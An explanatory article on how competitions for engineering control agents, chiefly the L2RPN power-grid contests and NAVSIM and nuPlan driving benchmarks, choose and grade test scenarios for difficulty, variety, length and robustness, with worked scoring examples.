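# How competitions for control agents choose test scenarios: difficulty, variety, length and robustness

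## What a control-agent competition tests, and the 2019 power-grid contest

In a control-agent competition, computer programs compete at operating a simulated system, such as a power grid, railway, car or computer network, one step at a time. Organisers supply the simulator and the rules, entrants submit their programs (the control agents), and the organisers rank the agents by their scores on the same small set of test cases. "Control" here means steering a system to keep it working or to reach a goal, as in engineering, not keeping untrusted AI systems in check.

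A long-running example is Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), which the French transmission operator RTE launched in 2019. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) reports that its contests ran every year until 2023. The format continued after the series ended. AI4REALNET, a research project on network operation, listed three contests for 2026 in its call for entrants, *AI Competitions*, covering power grids, railways and air traffic.

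Such a ranking shows which agent scored highest on the cases the organisers picked, but readers usually want to know which agent would cope with the real system. If the cases are all calm days, agents that gain a little extra efficiency rank highest, and nobody learns how they handle a crisis. If most of the cases are near-disasters, an agent can win by being cautious and unambitious.

### From a single step to a whole scenario

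A control agent receives an observation of the system and picks an action. The simulator then computes the next state, and the agent receives a new observation. *Design and implementation of an environment for Learning to Run a Power Network* (Lerousseau, 2021) describes this loop for the simulator of the 2019 contest. According to *Learning to Run a Power Network in a sustainable world*, slides by one of the organisers (Marot, 2020), an observation in the contest contains the flows on the power lines, production, consumption, the layout of the grid, and the date and hour. An action connects or disconnects one line, or rearranges the connections inside one substation.

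The simulator also returns a reward, a number that rates the step. Reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error, use the reward to improve before the contest. Other agents follow rules that engineers wrote, or simulate possible actions and choose the best. The 2019 contest drew all of these kinds of agents, and the loop is the same for each.

Each new state depends partly on the agent's action and partly on events the agent cannot control, such as a rise in evening demand or a drop in wind. In *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025) write this as p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), the probability that action aₜ in state sₜ leads to state sₜ₊₁. The agent does not know these probabilities. Because each state also depends on the one before, an action that reduces the load on a line at noon can leave the grid badly arranged for the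 evening.

This dependence makes a control contest harder to set up than an ordinary machine-learning contest, which needs only a fixed dataset with correct answers. In *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019), Marot, Donnot and colleagues, who organised the 2019 contest, compare the job to designing a video game.

A scenario is one test case in such a contest, consisting of a starting state, a course of outside events, the rules and a length. The length, counted in decision steps, is called the horizon. An episode is one agent's run through a scenario. Two agents in the same scenario face the same demand at six o'clock, but their episodes differ because they may have arranged the grid differently by then. A serious enough failure ends an episode before it reaches the horizon, which contest rules call a game over.

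A contest needs many scenarios because a single one is too easy to memorize. An entrant who knows the course of events can replay it in the simulator until a fixed list of actions works, then submit that list. Such an agent would do well without using its observations. A small selection of scenarios may also happen to suit one agent's particular strengths.

Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, show that the choice of test scenarios can change how algorithms compare. They re-examined published results for four learning algorithms on 14 maps of a benchmark built on the video game StarCraft. Across all 14 maps, an algorithm called QMIX beat one called VDN. They then narrowed the same results to six maps, two easy, two medium and two hard, a selection that looked balanced and is common in the field. The difference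 in performance disappeared, and VDN now seemed to need less training data.

### Average performance and robustness

Suppose a contest has n scenarios and an agent scores S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ on them. Three simple measures summarise the result:

- mean score = (S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₙ) / n
- share completed = (number of scenarios without a game over) / n
- worst score = the smallest of S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ

The mean score measures average performance, which can stay high despite failures on some scenarios if the other scores make up for them. Robustness is the ability to complete every scenario in a stated range without a catastrophic failure. The share of scenarios completed and the worst score help assess it.

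Take two invented agents and three scenarios, with scores from 0 to 100 and a zero for any game over.

| | Quiet Sunday | Weekday noon | Weekday evening peak | Mean score | Share completed | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 95 | 90 | 0 (game over) | 61.7 | 2 of 3 | 0 |
| Agent B | 60 | 55 | 50 | 55.0 | 3 of 3 | 50 |

Agent A has the better mean score but does worse on both of the other measures. Which agent is better depends on how much harm a blackout causes, so it can't be decided from the scores alone.

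The choice of scenarios matters as much as the choice of measure. Replacing the quiet Sunday with a second evening peak, on which each agent performs as it did on the first, lowers agent A's mean to 30 but agent B's only to 51.7. Agent B then wins on every measure. Removing the evening peak from the original three scenarios instead lets agent A win on the mean and the worst score and tie on the share completed. Agent A still has its weakness, but neither remaining scenario reveals it. Another drawback of the worst score is that a single scenario no agent can survive gives every agent a zero, so the measure can't rank them.

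All three measures describe the sampled scenarios, but the organisers care about a wider range. In *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Irpan and Song (2019) define the generalisation gap as an agent's mean expected reward over the sample minus its mean over the whole range. If R(θ) is the reward the agent expects to collect in scenario θ, the mean over n sampled scenarios is (1/n) · [R(θ₁) + … + R(θₙ)]. The mean over the whole range is E[R(θ)], which weights each scenario by how likely it is to come up. Their formula concerns the scenarios an agent trains on, but the same subtraction works for any sample an entrant has tuned an agent to. A large positive gap means the agent performs much worse across the whole range than on the sample.

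Irpan and Song point out that an agent with the best possible mean score over a range of cases may not be the best in each case. Their example is a simulated robot that observes only the positions and speeds of its joints, while the strength of gravity changes from case to case. Low and high gravity require different movements, but an agent that reacts only to its current observation cannot distinguish between them. The agent with the highest mean score is therefore a compromise, which they accept may be good enough when the aim is a robust agent.

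### Overfitting to an environment

Researchers worried that agents would do well on tests and badly elsewhere before the power-grid contests began. *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2011) describes the problem as a game between a designer, who builds an agent, and an evaluator, who tests it. The paper assumes the designer wants the best score even if the agent is useless elsewhere. It says real designers are mostly honest but can bias results unintentionally, and that a test that withstands a selfish designer also protects honest designers from this bias.

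Environment overfitting, by their definition, occurs when a designer customises a learning algorithm so closely to the test environment that it performs poorly in other environments for which it was meant. Their extreme case is Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. The best way to drive the car is well known, so a program that stores that solution outscores every program that has to learn, even though its score does not measure learning.

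Simulators make the problem worse. In a contest with a fixed dataset, the designer has too little data to be sure what the test will contain, which gives some protection. A designer with a simulator can run as many trials as the available computing power allows and adjust every setting until little about the test remains unknown.

Specialising is not a fault in itself, since a program for power grids need not be able to drive a car. Whiteson and colleagues therefore distinguish fitting, which customises an agent to the intended range at the expense of everything outside it, from overfitting, which customises it to the test at the expense of the intended range. The distinction depends on a stated range, so if a contest never states one, people can dispute whether a narrow winner is well fitted or overfitted.

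Their remedy is to draw many test environments from the intended range. In one earlier competition, agents had to hover a simulated helicopter in a different, unknown wind on each trial. Tuning could not remove that uncertainty, so the agents had to adapt in flight. For competitions, they also recommend keeping the range itself secret. Entrants then get a fixed set of environments to practise on, and a neutral party tests the agents on others. Their argument is about learning algorithms and whole environments, but it also applies to a contest between finished agents, with scenarios in place of environments.

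### The 2019 contest: a small grid under strain

A power grid consists of substations joined by lines, with power plants and consumers attached to the substations. Power spreads over all the available paths, and more of it takes the paths with less resistance, so nobody can send it from a chosen plant to a chosen town. Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation*, explain how this leads to blackouts. Current heats a line, and the heat grows with the square of the current. A line that gets too hot sags, and electricity may jump from it to the ground. Disconnecting the line first is safer, but its power then moves to other lines and may overload them. A chain of such disconnections is called a cascading failure.

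Operators can often prevent this by rerouting the power. They can switch a line off or on, or split a substation by dividing the lines that meet there into two groups with no direct connection between them. In Lerousseau's small example, a line carries more than its limit of 100, and splitting one substation brings it back to the limit. Such switching costs almost nothing, while the usual alternative, asking power plants to change their output, is expensive. RTE wanted to find out whether programs could make better use of switching, and the 2019 contest allowed agents no other actions.

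The contest used a standard test grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. Each step stood for five minutes. Even on so small a grid the choice is wide: the winning team, Lan, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *AI-Based Autonomous Line Flow Control via Topology Adjustment for Maximizing Time-Series ATCs*, counted 3,120 possible actions per step if an agent may change one substation and switch one line at once. They also list the rules on failure:

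- A line above 150% of its limit disconnects immediately.
- A line with a smaller overload disconnects if the agent has not relieved it within two steps, or ten minutes. In either case the line stays out of service for at least 50 minutes.
- After an agent has switched a line or a substation, it must wait 15 minutes before using the same one again.
- The episode ends in a game over if some demand goes unmet, if more than one power plant drops out, if part of the grid loses its connection to the rest, or if the simulator can no longer compute a valid flow of power.

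The contest opened in May 2019 and lasted six weeks. Marot and colleagues report 100 registrations and about 15 very active participants. Entrants could train on 1,000 scenarios of 28 days each, which is probably why van der Sar and colleagues describe the task as running a grid for a month. The scored scenarios lasted only one to three days.

During the contest, entrants could submit an agent as often as they liked to be run on a set of hidden validation scenarios. They got back a score for each scenario and, after a game over, the step at which it happened. This feedback was useful, but it also made it possible to overfit, since someone who learned that an agent kept failing on one evening could write a rule for that evening. The final ranking was therefore based on ten new, secret test scenarios, for which entrants learned only their total score. CodaLab's *L2RPN NEURIPS 2020* (2020),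 which gives the rules of a contest held the following year, explains that running agents on "different but similar test scenarios" in a final round tests them for overfitting. The final round made a difference in 2019, when two teams whose agents had completed every validation scenario each failed on one of the ten test scenarios.

An agent's score for a scenario was the sum of the spare capacity on the lines at every step, or zero if the scenario ended in a game over. Even with this heavy penalty, an agent that sometimes fails can have a higher mean score than one that never does. Lan and colleagues tested several versions of their agent on 200 one-day scenarios that it had not seen before. One version failed on 7 of them and had a mean score of 4,269.63. A more cautious version, which stepped in as soon as it expected a line to pass 85% of its limit, completed all 200, but its mean score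 was about 0.4% lower, at 4,253.40.

The two aims were compatible in this case. With the warning level raised from 85% to 92.5%, the agent again completed all 200 scenarios and reached a mean of 4,493.27, better than either. Means taken over completed scenarios only can mislead. The highest, 4,534.72, went to an agent that never did anything. It failed on 91 of the 200 scenarios, and those it completed were presumably the easy ones.

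By August 2026, agents had come close to mastering this grid. The best agent that Zetto and colleagues trained survived an average of 7,937 of the 8,064 steps in a four-week scenario, or 98.43%. An agent that did nothing lasted 847 steps. Zetto and colleagues call the benchmark effectively solved. Some episodes must still have ended early, but the average does not show whether a few ended very early or many stopped just short of the end.

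### How the organisers chose the scenarios

Marot and colleagues designed the whole environment around three principles: realism, feasibility and interest. Realism meant that the environment should reflect the operating limits of real grids and real patterns of supply and demand. Consumption in the contest followed the French profile, and the simulated plants included wind and solar power. Feasibility meant that it should be possible to finish each scenario using allowed actions. Interest meant that the harder scenarios should be challenging to finish and that most scenarios should be complex to optimise. Finishing the harder scenarios requires robustness, while optimising across most scenarios requires good average performance, so they designed the contest to test both from the start.

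Marot explains that the organisers balanced interest against feasibility mostly through the capacities of the lines. If capacities are generous, nothing overloads and any agent passes, but if they are very tight, no amount of switching helps.

The organizers used the same four criteria to pick individual scenarios for the validation and test sets. They say they chose the scenarios mainly to test robustness, which they describe as an agent's "ability to finish a given scenario".

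The first criterion was difficulty, and the scenarios ranged from easy ones, where no overload occurs even if the agent does nothing, to hard ones, for which the organisers' own simple agents had found no solution. Marot counts two easy, six medium and two hard scenarios among the ten used for testing. The stated reason for this spread is that it makes ties between contestants less likely. If every scenario were easy, all decent agents would finish all of them. The mix was chosen to help rank agents and does not show how often hard days occur on a real grid, so an agent's mean score over the ten scenarios is a poor forecast of how it would do over an ordinary winter.

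The organisers also varied the task. Some scenarios had overloads in the morning, and others had a peak in consumption in the evening. One scenario had no overloads, to check that agents do not act at random. In others the overloads went away by themselves, to check that agents do not overreact. These tests matter because needless switching can do real damage. The organisers note that doing nothing keeps this grid running most of the time and works much better than acting at random.

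The organisers applied the third criterion, diverse context, only to the day of the week. They wanted agents that could handle the grid on all seven days, not just at a few particular times. All the data represented winter months, when loads peak, so the contest did not test agents in summer conditions.

The scenarios lasted from one day (288 steps) to three days (864 steps). Long scenarios favour stable agents that plan ahead, while short ones favour greedy agents, which take whatever action looks best at the moment, because the scenario may end before the consequences appear. Using only one length would have given one of these types an advantage.

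Each criterion is sensible, but ten scenarios can cover only a few combinations of them. Three levels of difficulty, seven starting days and three lengths make 63 combinations, even without varying the task. An agent could handle a hard scenario, a Monday start and a three-day run in separate tests and still fail on a hard three-day run that starts on a Monday. After the contest, when the winning agents had failed on some of the month-long training scenarios, Marot and colleagues concluded that they should adjust or extend their criteria.

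## Grading scenarios by difficulty with simple baseline agents

Difficulty comes first among the 2019 criteria, and organisers have to judge it before any entrant has submitted an agent. They usually do this with baseline agents, simple reference agents whose behaviour is easy to understand. The procedure has four steps:

1. Build a pool of candidate scenarios, many more than the test needs.
2. Run one or more baseline agents on every candidate.
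3. Grade each candidate by the result, for example by whether the agent finished, what it scored or how often it had to act.
4. Draw test scenarios from every grade.

The grades are a forecast of how entrants will do, and that forecast can be wrong if their agents differ a lot from the baselines.

### Why a test needs a spread of difficulty

Suppose that n agents attempt a scenario which each of them either passes or fails, and that k of them pass. Every agent that passed has now beaten every agent that failed, so the scenario separates k(n − k) pairs of agents. The agents that passed remain tied with one another, and so do those that failed. Seven agents form 21 pairs:

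| Agents that pass (k) | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs separated, k(7 − k) | 0 | 6 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 6 | 0 |

If all seven agents pass a scenario, it separates no pairs of agents. If six pass, it separates six pairs, and if four pass, it separates twelve. A scenario that every agent fails, perhaps because it is impossible, is also useless for ranking.

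A test with scenarios of graded difficulty can separate more pairs of agents than one made up entirely of medium scenarios, even though a medium scenario separates the most pairs on its own. If the same four of the seven agents pass every medium scenario, six such scenarios separate the same 12 pairs as one does, and 9 pairs stay tied. Suppose instead that six agents pass the easiest of six scenarios, five pass the next, and so on down to the hardest, which only one agent passes. If a stronger agent also passes everything a weaker one passes, the best agent passes six scenarios, the second-best five and the weakest none, so no two agents have the same total. This takes at least six scenarios, because seven agents need seven different totals and five scenarios allow only six, from zero to five.

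A contest meant mainly to find a winner needs more hard scenarios than this, since easy ones only separate the weak agents from the rest. Marot and colleagues report that in 2019, three teams' agents completed all ten test scenarios and three other teams' agents each failed one. Counting completed scenarios would have left three teams tied for first. The contest avoided this because its score also measured spare capacity on the lines, so agents that completed the same scenario could still get different scores. With such a score, even an easy scenario helps a little with the ranking.

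### Three grades, then ten

The 2019 organisers used several baseline agents. The do-nothing agent leaves the grid in its standard layout. The organisers also used a set of agents, selected by experts, that each do nothing but keep the grid in a different fixed layout. Finally, they ran a greedy agent, which simulated every individual action at each step.

In the easy scenarios, the do-nothing agent had no overloads. In the medium ones, overloads occurred in the standard layout, but some other fixed layout could handle them. The hard scenarios were those that no member of this ensemble solved.

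Each member of the ensemble keeps one layout from start to finish, so a scenario could be rated hard simply because it requires a change of layout during the day. If the morning requires one layout and the evening another, every member fails, although an agent that switches at noon may get through without much trouble. Three teams had agents that completed every test scenario, including the hard ones.

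The organisers also used the baselines to tune the grid. They set the line capacities so that the do-nothing agent had overloads about 3% of the time, and the ensemble could solve 85% of those overloads. The remaining 15% gave entrants room to improve on the baselines. The greedy agent was less useful as a benchmark because it tended to get stuck in bad layouts that no single action could improve.

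*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (Manczak, Viebahn and van Hoof, 2023) uses a finer scale, with ten grades instead of three. Its 1,000 scenarios last 28 days each and run on a slightly adapted version of the same 14-substation grid. The baseline is a greedy expert agent that acts only when a line reaches 95% of its limit. The agent then simulates each of the 106 available actions one step ahead and picks the one that most reduces the heaviest load. The paper sorts the scenarios into ten groups of 100 by how many times this agent acted in each.

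Manczak and colleagues, unlike the contest organisers, wanted their training, validation and test sets to be equally difficult. They therefore split every group into 70 scenarios for training, 10 for validation and 20 for testing. The resulting 200 test scenarios have the same mix of difficulty as the whole pool, so an agent's mean score on them is a fair estimate of its mean over the pool.

Counting the baseline agent's actions gives a finer grade than pass or fail, because two scenarios that the agent completes can have different counts. But an agent that causes a blackout on the second day stops acting then, so a scenario it fails early may get a low count and look easy. Counting actions per day survived would reduce this problem, as would putting every scenario that the agent fails into the hardest group. The count also depends on the agent's skill, since a clumsy agent may need ten actions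 to fix what a better one fixes with one.

### Removing what a trivial agent can do

The main problem with a pool of candidate driving scenarios is that most of them are uneventful. Cars spend much of their time standing still or going straight at a steady speed, so a very crude planner (a control agent that chooses a car's path) can do well on a random sample.

*NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) is a driving benchmark built from 120 hours of recordings. An agent gets sensor data from one moment and commits to a path for the next four seconds, so each scenario contains a single decision. The score is zero if the car leaves the road or causes a collision with another road user. Otherwise, it depends on progress, comfort and how close the car came to a collision.

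Dauner and colleagues used a baseline agent that keeps the car's current speed and heading. On the unfiltered recordings it scored 79%, while the human drivers who made the recordings scored 91%. The researchers then removed every scenario in which the baseline scored above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, because such scenarios are nearly trivial. They also removed every scenario in which the human scored below 0.8, to ensure that an acceptable solution exists and to get rid of faulty recordings. The baseline's mean fell to 22%, and the human mean rose to 95%. About 103,000 scenarios remained for training and 12,000 for testing.

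Removing the scenarios where an agent succeeds necessarily lowers its mean score, just as removing those where humans fail raises theirs. Testing whether the remaining scenarios are hard for others therefore requires agents that were not used in the filtering. Dauner and colleagues tested a "blind" agent that receives the car's speed, its acceleration and whether to go left, right or straight on, but no sensor data about its surroundings. It scored 65.6% on the test set, while the agents with cameras or laser scanners scored between 83.4% and 84.0%.

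The filtered test therefore distinguishes agents that can see from agents that can't. On an older dataset, nuScenes, where about three quarters of the scenarios are straight driving, blind agents had matched the best results. But a blind agent still scores 65.6% on the filtered test, which is far too high for a test of driving. The filter removed only the scenarios that were trivial for one particular baseline, and many of the rest were easy for a slightly better one.

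Filtering out easy scenarios also makes it harder to catch agents that act for no reason, a problem that a graded selection avoids. The 2019 power-grid organisers kept one scenario without overloads to catch such agents. A driving test with most of the plain driving removed gives fewer chances to catch a car that brakes or swerves on an empty road.

A later version of the benchmark is much harder. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, introduced a test set called navhard, with difficult situations such as dense traffic and turns across oncoming cars. After the first four seconds, the agent must also plan from computer-generated views that place the car slightly off the human driver's path. Three of the agents appear in both benchmarks:

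| Agent | First NAVSIM test set | navhard, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant speed and heading | 20.6 | 11.4 |
| Blind agent | 65.6 | 14.1 |
| Latent TransFuser (cameras) | 83.8 | 25.1 |

Harder scenarios explain only part of the drop. Cao and colleagues also multiply the scores of the two stages, so an agent that gets 70% on both ends up with 49%, and they added several new rules that an agent can break. The blind agent's position between the other two is more informative. In the first test, its score was about 70% of the way from the crude baseline's to the camera agent's, but on navhard it was only about 20% of the way. In March 2026, the best agent using sensor data scored 54.5 on navhard. PDM-Closed, a planner that gets the exact positions of other vehicles instead of sensor data, scored 56.6, so there was still a lot of room for improvement.

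### Building a test from an agent's failures

Organisers can also run a strong agent and keep the scenarios on which it does worst. The best-known example uses nuPlan, a benchmark with 1,300 hours of driving from four cities and a simulator that runs each scenario for 15 seconds.

The strong agent was again PDM-Closed, which won nuPlan's own competition. It follows hand-written rules and keeps to the centre of its lane. Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* that it cannot change lanes, and they take its near-perfect score as a sign that nuPlan mostly covers basic driving.

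Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving*, defined two test sets on nuPlan. Both use the 14 types of scenario from the competition, such as particular kinds of turn or stop, and 20 scenarios of each type:

- For Test14-random, they drew the 20 at random.
- For Test14-hard, they ran PDM-Closed on 100 scenarios of each type and kept the 20 with the lowest scores.

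Taking 20 scenarios of each type stops one difficult type from filling the whole set, but it also makes "hard" relative to the type. If PDM-Closed does well on nearly all scenarios of some type, the 20 it does worst on may still be quite easy.

The selection rule for a third set, Test14-Inter, is closer to NAVSIM's than its name suggests. In *Reasoning Multi-Agent Behavioral Topology for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) kept a scenario if an agent that holds its current acceleration scored below 0.1 and the human driver scored at least 0.9, which left 1,340 scenarios. Both thresholds are much stricter than NAVSIM's, so the set contains only scenarios that the human handled well and the simple agent failed almost completely.

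Liu and colleagues also report how planners do on the random and hard sets. The simulator can run the surrounding cars in two ways, either replaying their recorded movements or letting them react to the tested car. These are the scores out of 100 for PDM-Closed, for Cheng and colleagues' PlanTF and for Liu and colleagues' BeTopNet, the last two of which learned from recordings of human drivers:

| Planner | Random, replayed traffic | Hard, replayed traffic | Random, reactive traffic | Hard, reactive traffic |
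|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 90.1 | 65.1 | 91.6 | 75.2 |
| PlanTF | 86.5 | 72.6 | 80.6 | 61.7 |
| BeTopNet | 90.2 | 77.1 | 85.7 | 68.8 |

With replayed traffic, PDM-Closed scores higher than PlanTF on the random set but much lower on the hard set. With reactive traffic, PDM-Closed scores higher on both.

Another drawback of looking for failures is that the agent does not always cause them. Hallgarten and colleagues ran PDM-Closed on Val14, another set of nuPlan scenarios, and examined all 51 cases in which it scored below 60%. In 20 of them the simulation had failed because the car started too close to an obstacle or off the road, or an object suddenly appeared in front of it. In 8 more, other cars behaved unrealistically, such as by running a red light. In another 13, the planner made basic mistakes, such as getting stuck at a stop line. Only 10 remained, 6 with pedestrians and 4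 with merging traffic, and the researchers found problems with the simulation in those too.

So more than half of these "hard" scenarios were faulty tests. Requiring the human driver to have done well, as NAVSIM and Test14-Inter do, should remove some of them, but Test14-hard has no such requirement. With replayed traffic, replaying the human driver's path scores 94.0 on the random set and 86.0 on the hard one. This is consistent with the hard set having more faulty scenarios, although some of the gap may come from scenarios where the human drove badly.

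### Choosing scenarios because they are rare

Organisers can choose scenarios for their rarity instead of relying on an agent's failures, so that the selection doesn't put any particular planner at a disadvantage. Waymo, the robotaxi company, did this in 2025 with WOD-E2E, a dataset of driving situations that each occur in less than 0.03% of everyday driving. Organisers still need to grade rare scenarios by difficulty, because rarity is not the same as difficulty. An unusual vehicle in the next lane may require no reaction, for example, while a left turn across traffic is hard despite being common.

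Rare situations are also expensive to find and too dangerous to stage, so Hallgarten and colleagues made their own from ordinary nuPlan recordings. They added roadworks, crashed cars, parked vehicles or pedestrians who step into the road, or changed the destination so that the car had to change lanes. The resulting benchmark, interPlan, has 80 scenarios. PDM-Closed scored 92% on common scenarios and 42% on interPlan, still the best result among the eight existing planners tested. GameFormer, a learned planner, dropped from 75% to 11%.

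Difficulty varied widely by scenario type. At accident sites, seven of the eight planners scored zero, so by the k(n − k) formula these scenarios separated only 7 of the 28 pairs of planners. In the lane-change scenarios, PDM-Closed averaged 62% without ever reaching the correct lane, because it earned points for driving safely and smoothly in the wrong one. A search for scores below 60% would have missed many of these scenarios, even though the planner failed the task in all of them.

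### Difficulty depends on the baseline

Test14-hard consists of the scenarios that PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, handled worst. This selection puts PDM-Closed at a disadvantage, and probably also agents that resemble it. Test14-hard is therefore a poor test of Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that a planner that learns by imitation generalises better to rare cases than methods with hand-written rules.

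Liu and colleagues report scores for ten planners on both the random and the hard set. With replayed traffic, PDM-Closed scores 25.0 points lower on the hard set. PDM-Hybrid, a close relative that combines rules with a learned model, scores 24.2 points lower, and the other eight score between 11.8 and 20.3 points lower. One would expect this pattern if the selection were biased against PDM-Closed and similar planners.

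With reactive traffic the pattern disappears. PDM-Closed loses 16.4 points and PDM-Hybrid 15.8, while PlanTF loses 18.9. This is possibly because Cheng and colleagues selected the scenarios using replayed traffic, where PDM-Closed's failures may include collisions that would not have happened if the other cars had been able to brake. The bias seems real but fairly narrow, since it affects one family of planners under one set of conditions, though that is enough to reverse a ranking.

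A comparison of all three sets makes the point more strongly. Liu and colleagues also scored several agents with a version of the NAVSIM score, again out of 100:

| Agent | Test14-random | Test14-hard | Test14-Inter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant acceleration | 59.2 | 55.2 | 10.8 |
| PDM-Closed | 88.8 | 81.1 | 83.3 |
| UrbanDriver (learned) | 78.8 | 73.1 | 85.4 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 76.8 | 81.3 | 87.1 |
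| BeTopNet (learned) | 83.3 | 81.3 | 89.4 |
| Recorded human driver | 83.2 | 78.6 | 95.0 |

Test14-hard is barely harder than a random sample for the constant-acceleration agent, but Test14-Inter, which was defined partly by that agent's failures, is nearly impossible for it. The three learned planners do better on Test14-Inter than on the random set, even though Test14-Inter is meant to contain difficult interactions. PDM-Closed drops from first place among the planners to last.

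The requirement that the human driver did well, which organisers introduced to keep the test fair, may have helped produce this result. It removes faulty recordings, which raises every planner's score. It may also bias the test towards planners that imitate human drivers, since it keeps only the situations in which imitation would have worked.

Agents disagree about difficulty outside nuPlan too. *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025) compares eight planners in CARLA, a driving simulator with artificial towns. These are the scores of three of them on three types of scenario, with the number of all eight that scored above 50:

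| Scenario type | PDM-Lite | TCP | Diffusion-Planner | Above 50, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming traffic enters the car's lane on a bend | 100.0 | 5.4 | 35.8 | 4 |
| Something crosses the road | 60.3 | 59.8 | 20.9 | 7 |
| Roadworks on a two-way road | 54.9 | 4.3 | 20.9 | 3 |

An organiser who graded these scenarios with PDM-Lite would call the bend easy, while one who used TCP would call it hard. Grades can differ even between fairly similar planners. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) tested two learned planners on the same computer-generated scenarios, in which another vehicle brakes dangerously. Flow Planner failed on 58% of them and Diffusion Planner on 15%.

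### Using several baselines

The simplest remedy is to grade with several baseline agents and count how many pass. In the CARLA example, counting the planners that score above 50 ranks the crossings as easiest, the bend in the middle and the roadworks as hardest, and this order doesn't depend on any single planner. The count also estimates k, which the organisers need for ranking. If future entrants resemble the eight planners, the bend should separate 16 of 28 pairs and the crossings only 7.

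This works only if the baselines are dissimilar. PDM-Closed and PDM-Hybrid lose almost the same number of points on the hard set, so an organiser who already uses one would learn very little by adding the other. A good panel for driving might include a crude agent, a rule-based planner and a planner that learned from human driving, because these are likely to fail for different reasons. The "hard" grade in the 2019 power-grid contest had a narrow basis by that standard, since every member of the ensemble was a fixed layout and none of them could switch.

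Organisers can also calibrate on several capable models instead of simple baselines, as Gaia2, a benchmark for AI assistants, did. Capable models are closer to what entrants will submit, so their results should predict difficulty for entrants better. But these models often share training data and methods, and therefore weaknesses, and the grades need updating as models improve. If one of the models also competes, organisers can grade the scenarios for it using only the other models' results, so that its own failures do not count against it twice.

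An easier precaution is to publish results on a random set next to those on the hard one, as Cheng and colleagues did. Readers can then see that PDM-Closed and PlanTF swap ranks between the two sets, and ask whether the scenarios or the selection rule caused the swap.

A scenario set biased against one agent can still be useful. A grid operator that already uses an agent has good reason to collect the scenarios where it fails and test every possible successor on them, to see whether the successor fixes the known problems. Using the same set to rank the old agent against the new one would be unfair, because the set lacks the new agent's own worst scenarios.

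## Keeping scenarios solvable but not too easy

A "hard" grade in the 2019 power-grid contest meant only that the organisers' baseline agents had found no solution, so a hard scenario may have been impossible. If agents can only pass or fail, an impossible scenario can't be used to rank them, and neither can one that they all pass.

Whether a scenario can be solved depends on the simulator, the rules and the actions agents may take, so it changes only when the organisers change one of these. But a scenario can become too easy as stronger agents enter, so one that separates this year's agents well may not separate next year's.

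Impossible scenarios also make scores misleading. If 3 of 24 scenarios are impossible, a perfect agent completes only 21, or 87.5%, and readers who don't know why will suspect a weakness in the agent. Entrants who see their agent fail an impossible scenario during the contest may spend weeks trying to fix the failure.

### Leaving one route open

In 2019, Marot and colleagues controlled the difficulty of scenarios mainly through the line limits. Their 14-substation grid has a southern and a northern part, connected only by two corridors of lines, one in the west and one in the east. Agents could move power from one corridor to the other by switching, but they could not create a third corridor. If both corridors had overloads at once, no rerouting would relieve them all.

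The organisers therefore set tight limits mostly on the western corridor. They gave the other lines limits above the highest flow they had observed in the standard layout, so in that layout only the lines with tight limits overloaded, and the eastern corridor had room to take some of the power. An agent that rearranges the grid also changes the flows, though, and can overload a line that was safe before.

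The organisers also left out maintenance and sudden line failures because they expected that losing a line on such a small grid would usually make the scenario infeasible. This kept the scenarios solvable but made them less realistic, since real operators have to deal with both maintenance and failures.

### What a solution proves

The organisers' ensemble of fixed layouts solved 85% of the overloads, so those were certainly solvable. Its failure on the other 15% does little to show that they were unsolvable, because a different layout, or a change of layout at the right moment, might have worked.

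The 85% also refers to overloads, and an agent has to get through every overload in a scenario to complete it. If a scenario has four overloads and the ensemble has an independent 85% chance of solving each, its chance of solving all four is 0.85⁴, or about 52%. Real overloads are not independent, since several often have the same cause, but the example shows how much lower the percentage of scenarios solved can be than the percentage of overloads solved.

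Two overloads may also need different layouts. The agent then has to get from one layout to the other in time, within the limits on how much and how often it may switch. A scenario can therefore be impossible even if each overload could be solved on its own.

Three teams completed every test scenario in 2019, which proved that the two "hard" ones were solvable. An oracle, which computes a solution with knowledge of the future, can also prove that a scenario is solvable, without any entrants. After the contest, Marot and colleagues ran agents from three leading teams on a larger batch of month-long training scenarios, and the agents failed on 5, 9 and 11 of them. No agent completed scenario 37, which may be impossible or may just have been too hard for the agents of 2019.

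### The scenarios nobody finished in 2020

The 2020 contest had a robustness track, in which an opponent disconnected lines, and an adaptability track, in which the share of renewable energy varied. Each track used 24 test scenarios, each a week long. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) reports that there were nine scenarios in the robustness track and seven in the adaptability track that no agent completed.

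Seven of the nine in the robustness track fell between November and March, when higher consumption puts more load on the grid. The organisers looked at how the agents had failed and sorted the nine into three groups:

- Four looked hard but feasible with switching alone.
- Three would have required agents to combine switching with changes to the output of power plants.
- Two looked nearly impossible without actions that the contest did not offer, such as controlling the voltage or cutting off some consumers.

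The 2020 rules allowed agents to change the output of power plants, so seven of the nine scenarios were probably solvable. An organiser who removed every unfinished scenario as infeasible would have lost those seven, which are useful for testing better agents later.

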